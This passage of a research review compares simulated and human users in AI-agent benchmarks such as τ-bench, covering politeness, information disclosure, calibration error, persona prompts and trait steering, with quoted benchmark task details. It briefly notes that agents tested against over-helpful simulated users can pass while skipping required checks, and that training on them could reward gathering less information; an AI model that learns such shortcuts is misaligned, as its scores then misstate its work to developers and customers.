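In a test with 1,000 simulated users, the link would keep 50 of them from being misled, and the developer might decide that it isn't worth the clutter. Among 1,000 real users, it would keep 300 from being misled. The test is wrong about both how many users are misled and how many the link helps, although it happens to show correctly that the link halves the number misled.

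A simulated user's excess accuracy can also affect the rest of the conversation. If it spots a false claim by the agent, it may object, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself and finish the task. The transcript then shows an agent that recovers well from its mistakes, but a real user who believed the claim would not have prompted the recovery. Giving the simulated user a false belief at the start does not reliably fix this, because models sometimes correct the belief they are supposed to hold.

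How much this matters depends on where the relevant knowledge comes from. In the τ-bench task with Mei Davis, the prices and order details are invented, so the model playing her cannot know them unless they are in her instruction or the agent provides them. But on questions about medicine, tax or consumer rights, the model may know the answer better than most of the people it stands for. Before relying on simulated users in these areas, a developer could plant the same false claims in conversations with a small group of people and with simulated users, and count how often each group objects.

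## People put in place of simulated users on the same agent tasks

The most direct check on a simulated user is to give its instructions to a person and run the same test again. The agent, tasks and scoring program stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the user's side of the conversation. Two teams have done this with τ-bench, a customer-service test. Both found that simulated users were more polite than people, but they disagree about when simulation makes an agent look better than it is.

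### 451 people on 165 tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant read a task instruction, played the customer it described and talked to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent. Because people also differ from one another, the team compared the three human groups to see how closely a perfect simulator could be expected to match people.

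Two details of the procedure could affect the comparison. The team kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the questionnaire properly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reader had accepted. This filter may have removed some of the careless or stubborn behaviour that distinguishes people from models. The chat window also showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which the simulated user in τ-bench doesn't see. This may have made the agent seem less human to participants.

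### Politeness, information, doubt and annoyance

Zhou and colleagues compared users' messages in four respects, mostly by counting words and patterns. *Communication style* covers features such as politeness and message length. *Information pattern* covers how much users reveal and how early. *Clarification* covers questions, hedging and objections. *Error reaction* covers emotional or accusing language and changes of approach.

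Three words or fewer made up the whole message in 29.0% of people's messages, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people included 2.6. GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and UserLM-8B less than half as often as people. People used more accusing language than any of the simulators. GPT-4o proposed another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

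In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name, postcode and order number, the human participant typed only the name and postcode. The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the participant later said he wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, wrote that it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The participant sent eight messages in total, compared with three from GPT-4o.

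To turn such comparisons into a score, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the rate of some behaviour among simulated users and H the rate among people,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal rates score 100. The rates for polite messages give 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100, and those for short messages give 7. Because the formula compares average rates, it can miss variance compression. A simulator whose customers all express doubt in about one message in fourteen would match the human average, even if that average came from a few people who hesitate constantly and many who never do.

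The counts for error reaction need care, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulator that leads the agent into fewer mistakes would have fewer to react to, and could score badly even if it reacted to each one as a person would.

### Success rates and the index

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Treating the 495 human conversations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 68% for the success rate with people, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Zhou and colleagues say that over-cooperation creates an "easy mode" for the agent. That is plausible, but simulated users differed from people in many ways at once, so this design can't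 separate the effect of volunteering information from that of, say, making fewer mistakes.

The agent did worse with the four specialised user models than with people. Zhou and colleagues put this down to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. Simulated users can therefore make an agent's success rate unrealistically low as well as unrealistically high.

Their User-Sim Index combines six scores with equal weight: the four behavioural scores, agreement with people's ratings of the agent, and 100 minus the *calibration error* in percentage points. Calibration error is the weighted average, over groups of tasks, of the gap between success rates with simulated users and with people. The table shows seven of the 31 simulators and the result of comparing people with other people.

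| Who plays the user | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.069 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.122 | 76.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 48.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 0.094 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.331 | 70.9 |
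| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.5 | 73.2 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 0.099 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.212 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.188 | 58.4 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.215 | 46.5 |

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 on the index, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores tended to rise with general capability only in the GPT family.

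The largest gaps are in style, where the best of the 31 simulators scored 60.8. Most simulators are much closer to human behaviour in information pattern, which seems more likely to affect whether an agent succeeds. A developer who cares mainly about success rates should therefore look at the separate scores as well as the index. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than Qwen3-Next-80B, largely because its error reactions look more human, but its calibration error is more than three times as large. Llama-4-Maverick's calibration error is not far from 0.069, the figure between one group of people and another.

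Even the calibration errors are not reliable to the three decimal places reported. A fuller set of results in the same paper gives different values for many simulators, including 0.172 for GPT-5.1 and 0.087 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, although in both sets DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index and GPT-5.1 is less well calibrated than Qwen3-Next-80B.

### Three verdicts on the same conversation

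In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated the agent after each conversation. The team also had language models rate the same conversations, which separates errors in rating from errors in playing the user. The detailed results are for GPT-5.1. It rated whether the agent seemed human ("no", "partially" or "yes") an average of 1.11 steps higher than people did, or 55% of the whole range. It also rated the agent too highly overall, by 18% of the range, and overestimated how much users would want to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount for leniency would not correct all its ratings.

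Participants' verdicts also differed from τ-bench's automatic scores. In conversations scored as failures, 70.6% of participants said the agent had succeeded. In conversations scored as successes, 33% reported failure or only partial success, so at most 67% reported success. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success in either set of conversations. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities also hardly differed between the two sets.

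Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program's score is largely unrelated to quality as people perceive it. When participants disagree with the program, though, they may be wrong. A participant can't see the shop's database, and may leave satisfied after the agent has refunded the wrong card. A customer may also be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. Conversely, an agent that correctly refuses a request can score 1 while the customer gets nothing. The program gave a score of 1 to 81% of the conversations in which participants said that policy had prevented the agent from completing the task. A company needs to know both whether its agent followed the rules and whether customers got what they came for. Replacing simulated users with people makes a τ-bench score a better measure only of whether the agent followed the rules.

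### Errors that cancel in the average

*Lost in Simulation* used fewer tasks but far more people on each. About 360 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 shop tasks, giving about 80 human conversations per task. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Changing the language model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements developers hope to detect.

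The team sorted the tasks into six groups according to how often the agent had succeeded with simulated users in five runs, from 0% to 100%. If group b contains n_b of the N tasks, and the success rates are s_b with simulated users and h_b with people, then

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|.

Simulation was furthest off in two of the groups. Where simulated users never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%. With equal weights, the calibration error over these two groups is

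½ × |0 − 30.8| + ½ × |60 − 39.0| = 25.9 points.

Averaging the success rates first would hide most of these differences. The simulated average is 30% and the human average is 34.9%, a gap of 4.9 points, because an underestimate in one group offsets an overestimate in the other. Both teams therefore use absolute differences. However, absolute differences don't show whether simulation made the agent look better or worse, and random variation always increases them, which is one reason two groups of people in the study by Zhou and colleagues still differed by 0.069.

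### Are hard tasks really easier for people?

According to *Lost in Simulation*, tests with simulated users underestimate the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. But the paper uses the same simulated runs to determine which tasks count as hard, so regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern.

Suppose that an agent's true success rate on some task is 30% with both simulated users and people, so the simulation is perfect. The chance that the agent fails all five simulated runs is 0.7^5, or 17%, so about 17 out of a hundred such tasks will land in the 0% group. The agent will then succeed on those tasks 30% of the time with people, and the simulation will appear to have underestimated it by 30 points. The reverse happens on tasks where the agent was lucky in all five runs. Errors at the extremes can also go in only one direction, since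 a rate of 0% can't be an overestimate and a rate of 100% can't be an underestimate.

How much of the gap regression to the mean explains depends on how true success rates are distributed across tasks. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7. For the 0% group that is 14%, so regression would account for nearly half of the 30.8-point gap. For the 60% group the expected rate is 57%, so regression would account for only 3 of the 21 points. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore the better supported of the two findings, although each group contains so few tasks that one unusual task could shift its average considerably.

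The groups are unstable, even in the team's own data. When the team added a line to the prompt asking simulated users to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed group, although the overall simulated success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%. The new line may have caused some of these changes, but chance alone would cause many. A task with a true success rate of 50% would land in a different group on a second set of five runs about three times out of four. A better design would use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to measure the simulated success rate.

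People may still do better than simulated users on some hard tasks. One task in the 0% group asks the user to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for "the other bottle" of 1,000 ml that the user recently ordered, and allows a different material if the exact bottle is unavailable. People can read this instruction in several ways, some of which may lead the agent to the right result, but five runs of one model may repeat the same unsuccessful reading.

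### Who the simulated user resembles least

An average over all participants would also hide differences between groups. In the United States, *Lost in Simulation* compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, and the gap was wider among older participants. Simulated success rates also matched the rates for AAVE speakers less closely. Among participants from the other three countries, simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English.

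One common failure was an *argument error*, in which the agent takes the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right lamp for the wrong model. Among participants aged 55 and over, this happened in 45.8% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 23.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. Among those aged 18 to 34, the rates were 36.8% and 27.9%. With simulated users the rate was 32.2%, which did not reveal that the agent served older AAVE speakers much worse than older Standard American English speakers.

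How much people wrote doesn't explain the gap. AAVE speakers averaged 12.4 words per message and Standard American English speakers 12.6, in conversations of almost the same length. The analysis also accounted for education and experience with AI. But the team kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, so dialect and race varied together. Participants also reported their everyday dialect, and people who speak AAVE may not type it to a shop's chatbot. The disparity is a reason to recruit these users for tests, whatever its cause. Instructing a simulated user to write in AAVE might not reproduce the disparity, because written dialect may not be its cause.

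The study reveals less about age elsewhere, because all participants outside the United States were between 18 and 34.

Members of the team also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with humans, matched for task difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones, the user alone in 18 simulated and 28 human ones, and both parties in one simulated and five human ones. A developer who reads only simulated transcripts would probably concentrate on mistakes in carrying out requests and give less attention to helping customers who are vague or have misunderstood something. The samples are small, so the difference of 22 percentage points in failures blamed on the user alone has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 2 to 42 points.

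Some of these human errors may not occur among real customers. For example, a participant can ask for the wrong keyboard after misreading the instruction sheet, which a real customer doesn't have. Real customers can err in other ways, such as misremembering an order or changing their minds, but the instructions in both studies largely rule these out.

### Why the two studies agree only partly

The studies agree most clearly on politeness. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their messages and people in 19.9%. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users were more polite than people. The results on whether the agent or the user caused a failure also fit the idea that simulated users create an easy mode for agents. If simulated users follow their instructions more accurately than people do, a larger share of the remaining failures will be the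 agent's fault.

Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators inflate success rates overall, while *Lost in Simulation* found errors in both directions. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues used all 165, whereas *Lost in Simulation* used 18 that span the whole range of difficulty. Runs with simulated users always failed on some of those 18, so any error there had to be an underestimate. The agents also differed. GPT-5.2 may gain more from a helpful customer than the older GPT-4o did, but neither study tested this with people.

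The instructions differed too. *Lost in Simulation* removed names and personality descriptions from the tasks and had every user start by giving an email address. This avoids the trouble that the person playing Daiki Johnson had in identifying himself, and so removes some of the advantage of a simulated user that gives its details neatly. It may also help explain why the conversations in that study looked so similar on the surface. Simulated users averaged 13.4 words per message, and the human groups averaged between 11.2 and 14.8.

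Both studies are also limited because their human participants were acting. They had no air purifier to return and no money at stake. Someone paid to finish a task may persist with an agent that a customer would abandon, or may take less care than a customer whose own refund depends on the details. *Lost in Simulation* told its participants to complete every request. Both studies therefore measure how far simulated users differ from people playing the same part, and people pursuing their own goals might differ from the simulated users and the actors alike.

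### Prompts that fix one behaviour and spoil another

To try to make simulated users less polite and less forthcoming, Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini for 50 tasks. The prompt instructed the simulated user to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

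| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the early release of information moved towards the human values. Uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate, rose to twice that rate. The prompt asked for frustration, but emotional language became rarer. Success rates with simulated users also moved further from those with people, which made the test worse for its main purpose. The standard prompt had some errors in opposite directions, so correcting only some of them can upset a partly accidental balance.

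*Lost in Simulation* also tested a narrower instruction, which told the simulated user to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. The team regrouped the tasks after each change, so chance differences in the grouping probably contributed to these shifts. Neither prompt is a safe correction for other tests without new human data.

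### When people meet a better and a worse assistant

In both τ-bench studies, people talked to only one agent, so the results concern level fidelity. To measure effect fidelity, researchers have to see how people respond when the agent changes. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of their simulators with a second agent, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked in nearly the same order on the index. But the human results in that comparison still came from people who had talked to the GPT-5.2 agent.

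In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked 897 paid participants to look for clothes with a shopping assistant, as if shopping for themselves, and collected 4,146 conversations. A program sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to one designed to misread keywords, dwell on trivia and search badly. Participants didn't know there were two assistants. Afterwards, they reviewed each turn and recorded how they had felt.

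People were less satisfied with the bad assistant than with the good one (average ratings of 0.23 and 0.38) and more frustrated (0.16 and 0.06). They also accepted 10.8% fewer of the bad assistant's recommendations, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which described real users as brief and instructed the model to quit if it became too annoyed. The second received the three most similar human conversations as examples at every turn. The third was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on the human conversations. To test whether the simulators could handle an unfamiliar assistant, the team gave them data only from conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. The team calls this *counterfactual validation*.

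Two members of the team report the results in an article also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The simulator with only a prompt stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant, even though it was allowed to quit. The two simulators that used human data showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations. A program trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones still identified nearly all the simulated ones, including those from the trained simulator, whose grammar was too perfect and turn-taking too regular. A simulated user can therefore react to a worse agent in the same direction as a person would, even if it is easy to recognise as artificial.

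The direction is better established than the size. Meshi and colleagues also had a language model rate how people had felt in each conversation. Its ratings showed a larger difference between the assistants than people's own reports did, so a model's ratings of simulated frustration may overstate how strongly simulated users react. Training a simulator on human conversations doesn't guarantee realistic reactions either, as Tennenholtz and colleagues found when they paired their standard shoe-shopping simulator with a terse assistant.

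*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 assistants for mathematics and writing, with human annotations of 909 conversations, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary. Simulated users agreed better with human evaluations when they received a profile of the user. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that adding profiles is unreliable on its own, which fits the result of their own persona prompt.

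### Right about the assistants, wrong about the person

A simulated population may rank assistants correctly even when its members are poor stand-ins for particular people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people with their digital twins on two shopping tasks, using Amazon's assistant Rufus. The twins took about as many turns as the people and mostly made the same decision on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted, and its maximum is 1.) But the twins' sequences of actions had little in common with the people's, and only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

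The F1 score is weak evidence that the twins can predict what individuals will do, because if 82% of people bought something, a twin that always bought would also score 0.9. The 2% figure may understate the twins' accuracy, since a shop offers many similar products and the same person might choose a different one on a second visit. The twins' ratings of the assistant are more informative. The twins agreed with people about whether its answers were relevant and coherent, but reported lower satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, inflated ratings, so testers can't assume that simulated users always err towards praise.

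*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with people's own consistency. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one given a description of the user in its prompt, one trained on the pooled preferences of many people, and one trained to adapt to each person's earlier ratings. Participants chose their topics within broad themes, such as their values or emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment, using that person's earlier profile.

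People preferred the two models trained on preference data to the other two, and the simulated participants recovered the overall ranking. On individual judgements, the simulated participants agreed with people far less than people agree with themselves. They also raised different topics from people, varied much less from one another, and were more influenced by a model's position on the screen. Kirk and colleagues placed the models in random positions, so a preference for one part of the screen would tend to cancel out across hundreds of participants but would still distort many individual choices.

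Errors that favour a particular model do not cancel out. The models trained on preference data were also wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people preferred this in short conversations. A simulated participant might prefer the same models for the same reasons, or only because their answers are longer. Agreement on a ranking of four models doesn't show which, and people and their simulated twins might disagree about a new model that gave long but cold answers.

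With human participants, adapting a model to the individual brought only a marginal gain over training it on everyone's pooled preferences. This was the closest comparison in the experiment and the one for which personal detail matters most. Simulated participants that misjudge individuals are therefore poorly suited to measuring that gain, though they can show a developer that both trained models beat the untrained one.

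## Experiments that change only the simulated user

Several teams have avoided the cost of recruiting people by changing only the model that simulates the user. They keep the agent, the tasks and the scoring fixed, and record how much the agent's success rate changes from one user model to another. The gap of nearly nine points between two user models in *Lost in Simulation* came from a test of this kind. Because no people take part, the experiment measures only how sensitive an agent's score is to the choice of simulated user. It can't show which of the simulated users, if any, are realistic.

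### Seven users for one agent

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran a GPT-5.5 agent through 375 tasks with each of seven models playing the user. The tasks come from the τ-bench family and cover telecom support, an airline, a shop and a bank. They recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether the simulated user followed its own instructions.

For the second question, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria per task, each tied to a quoted passage of the user's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude then graded every conversation without knowing which model had played the user. A conversation counts as faithful only if the user meets every criterion that applies.

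| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | Share of faithful conversations | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | 5.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | 18.4 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 | 2.5 cents |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 | 1.8 cents |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 | 1.4 cents |

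The same agent appears to solve 64% or 80% of the tasks, depending on the simulated customer. The range was widest on retail tasks (58.8% to 88.6%) and narrowest on banking tasks (41.2% to 45.8%), where the agent did poorly with every simulated customer.

Each simulator attempted each task only once, so some of this spread is chance. Even if all seven simulators were equally easy to serve, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by up to about 6 points. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves the range from 15.2 points to 7.6, which is not much more than chance might produce.

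### Passing a task without being tested on it

In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. The most common violation was *premature disclosure*, in which the user gives information before the agent asks for it, even though every simulated user had instructions to wait. In one telecom task, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the user, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The task was meant to test whether the agent would gather such details itself. An agent that never asked for them could pass with this user but get stuck with one who waited.

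The agent's success rate barely changes when the simulated user discloses information prematurely. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without a given violation for each simulator in each domain. When the user departed from its goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting an outcome it should have refused, the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average. With premature disclosure, it was only 4.3 points lower on average, and 3.3 points higher in the median comparison.

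In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the user disclosed too much. Each simulator ran each task only once, so its conversations with and without excess disclosure come from different tasks, some of which may have needed less work. But the difference appeared with all seven simulators, and it is what one would expect if the user does part of the agent's job. Jain and Sandhu point out that training an agent on such conversations would reward it for gathering less information, though they did not train one to test whether it would learn to do this.

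Equal scores can come from rather different tests. In telecom, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated user, but Sonnet followed its instructions in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These fidelity figures depend largely on Claude's judgment, because Claude both wrote the criteria and applied them. For the human check, one author read ten tasks and another 50 criteria or verdicts. In Telecom, a program can check the simulated user without a model by comparing the user's own tool calls with the required ones. The user missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, but 23 of those 54 still passed every criterion. Counting the missed actions would not have changed the ranking of the simulators.

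Jain and Sandhu also say that they measure how well the simulated user follows instructions, not how closely it resembles a person. A simulated user that never began with its name and number would get a better fidelity score but could be less like a real customer, because many real callers do begin that way.

### Changing one behaviour at a time

Replacing one model with another changes many behaviours at once. To isolate single behaviours, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on web apps, games and documents. They ran each replay twice with the same agent and the same opening request, once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a user altered in one of ten ways. An altered user might state all their requirements at the start, approve broken work, stop early, or be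 lenient with one particular agent.

The ten changes to the simulated user were meant to test the measures that researchers use to judge simulators. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the changes. None detected the user who favoured one agent, although the favouritism shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Their combined scores were also higher for users who accepted broken work than for unaltered users.

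The team's own set of measures detected all ten changes, but this result is less impressive because a change counted as detected if any one of the many measures fell, and the same team designed both the changes and the measures. Simulated users who stopped early scored better than the ordinary ones on the team's measures of group behaviour. The ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real users, so stopping early brought session length closer to the human figure.

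### Impatient, talkative and unclear users

Other experiments make the simulated user difficult on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines four kinds of uncooperative behaviour, drawn from marketing research and real chatbot logs. Some users ask for things the agent can't do, such as booking a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. Talkative users go off on tangents and complain if the agent ignores them. Impatient users become more likely to get angry each time the agent fails or takes too long, and once angry, they stay cynical. Unclear users write "Book train, 2" or send a message cut off in the middle.

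A separate program tracks which facts the user has passed on and makes sure that all of them eventually arrive. The team discarded and reran any conversation where some didn't, so a drop in success can't be due to missing information. The table gives success rates in percent for five agents on 89 booking tasks adapted from the MultiWOZ dataset.

| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Tangents | Impatience | Unclear messages |
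|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

Tangents lowered success the most. Over these tasks and 157 from τ-bench, the average drop was 29.1% relative to the success rate with cooperative users, or about 11 percentage points. The other behaviours caused relative drops of between 11% and 18%. None of the five agents is a current frontier model, so the size of the drops may differ for newer models.

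All five agents apologised far more often when the simulated user was impatient and angry, and each reply used up one of the 30 steps that the test allows. The delay could provoke more anger. Shim and colleagues think this loop explains why performance fell most for the agents that apologised most. The simulated user stays until it has delivered everything on its list, even when a real customer might have hung up. The team also left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because agents did this far too readily when users were difficult.

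The way a tester produces the behaviour also affects the agent's success rate. When Shim and colleagues only described tangents and unclear messages in the simulated user's prompt, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 87.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks. When they used their own system to produce the same two behaviours, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 76.1%. Nine annotators preferred that system's users to the prompted ones about 70% of the time, which suggests that its users were more realistic but doesn't show how closely they resembled people.

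He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, bypass the prompt. They take four pairs of replies to the same message, one impatient and one not, and average the difference in the model's internal activations. This gives a direction P for impatience. While the model plays the user, they add it to the model's internal state h,

h ← h + αP,

where α sets how impatient the user should be. They built similar directions for confusion, scepticism and incoherence, and added all four traits to τ-bench tasks. The average loss of performance ranged from 4% to 20% across frontier agents of the time, and the worst single drop was 46%.

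Before adding any trait, He and colleagues checked whether their small user model, Llama-3.1-8B, could fairly replace GPT-4o as the simulated user. With GPT-4o as the agent, switching the user model to Llama changed the success rate from 35.2% to 40.0% on airline tasks, from 60.4% to 55.0% on shop tasks and from 44.0% to 55.0% on telecom tasks. The team calls this performance comparable, but shifts of 5 to 11 points are about as large as many of the effects that these experiments attribute to a difficult temperament.

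Traits also interact. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support for online shops, gave simulated users different combinations of three traits (calm or angry, patient or impatient, clear or vague) on 20 tasks. A GPT-4o agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient, clear users and 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. Vagueness alone lowered the success rate by 13.3 percentage points and anger alone by 3.3. The team chose these tasks because the persona strongly affected them, so the effect would probably be smaller on a typical task.

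An agent's average score over such users depends on the proportion of difficult ones the tester includes. *AgentWorld* (2026) draws hundreds of simulated users from personality distributions that the tester sets, so the tester can skew the population towards impatience. If an agent succeeds with 60% of patient users and 40% of impatient ones, its score is 50% when half the users are impatient and 58% when a tenth are. Testers can measure both success rates in the experiment, but they need other data to find the proportion of real customers who are impatient.

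### Borrowing the manners of real users

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) took writing habits from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, instead of choosing temperaments themselves. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote a list of up to 15 commands with examples from that person's messages. A command might be to leave out the final full stop, or to write "hmm" when hesitating.

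To test whether the profile helped, the team re-enacted 600 of the conversations with and without it. GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. The match rate was 24.2% without the profile and 45.3% with it. Technical competence matched about 93% of the time either way. Over the other four respects (temperament, writing style, sharing of information, and pacing), the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so even with a profile, the simulated user failed to match about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles and played both the user and the agent, so the scores depend heavily on how that one model judges a match.

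Zhu, Tan and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to six models playing τ-bench customers. The agent was the same throughout and ran on GPT-4.1. The table shows its success rate (%) on the retail tasks under three versions of the customer's instructions: the original, one with all directions about mood and manner removed, and that stripped version with a real person's style added.

| Simulated user | Original | Stripped | With real style |
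|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.1 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| Average | 61.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

Giving the simulated users real people's styles lowered the models' average result by 3.5 points on the shop tasks and 3.2 on the airline tasks. The paper treats this as meaningful friction that tests with cooperative simulators miss, but the evidence for a drop of that size is weak. Assigning different profiles to the same tasks moved a model's result by more than that, an average of 5.9 points on the shop tasks and 8.0 on the airline tasks. Most of the drop on the shop tasks also comes from gpt-oss-20b, which, according to the paper, ignores the message that contains the profile. Without that model, the average drop shrinks to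 1.1 points on the shop tasks but grows to 5.3 on the airline tasks.

The simulated user also causes some of the failures. One airline task requires the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulated user with a hesitant style agreed to cancel at the first attempt. Another failure looks more like a real weakness in the agent. A user asking for compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent mistook it for a request to cancel.

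### The same instruction, different extremes

Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that models can exaggerate an instruction about behaviour into something no customer would type, and that some models go further than others. They call this *directive amplification*. Told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. With the original instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters and 16.7% contained words of frustration. After the team removed the instructions about behaviour, those figures fell to 514 characters and 2.1%. GPT-4o's rate of frustrated messages hardly changed, going from 1.2% to 0.9%.

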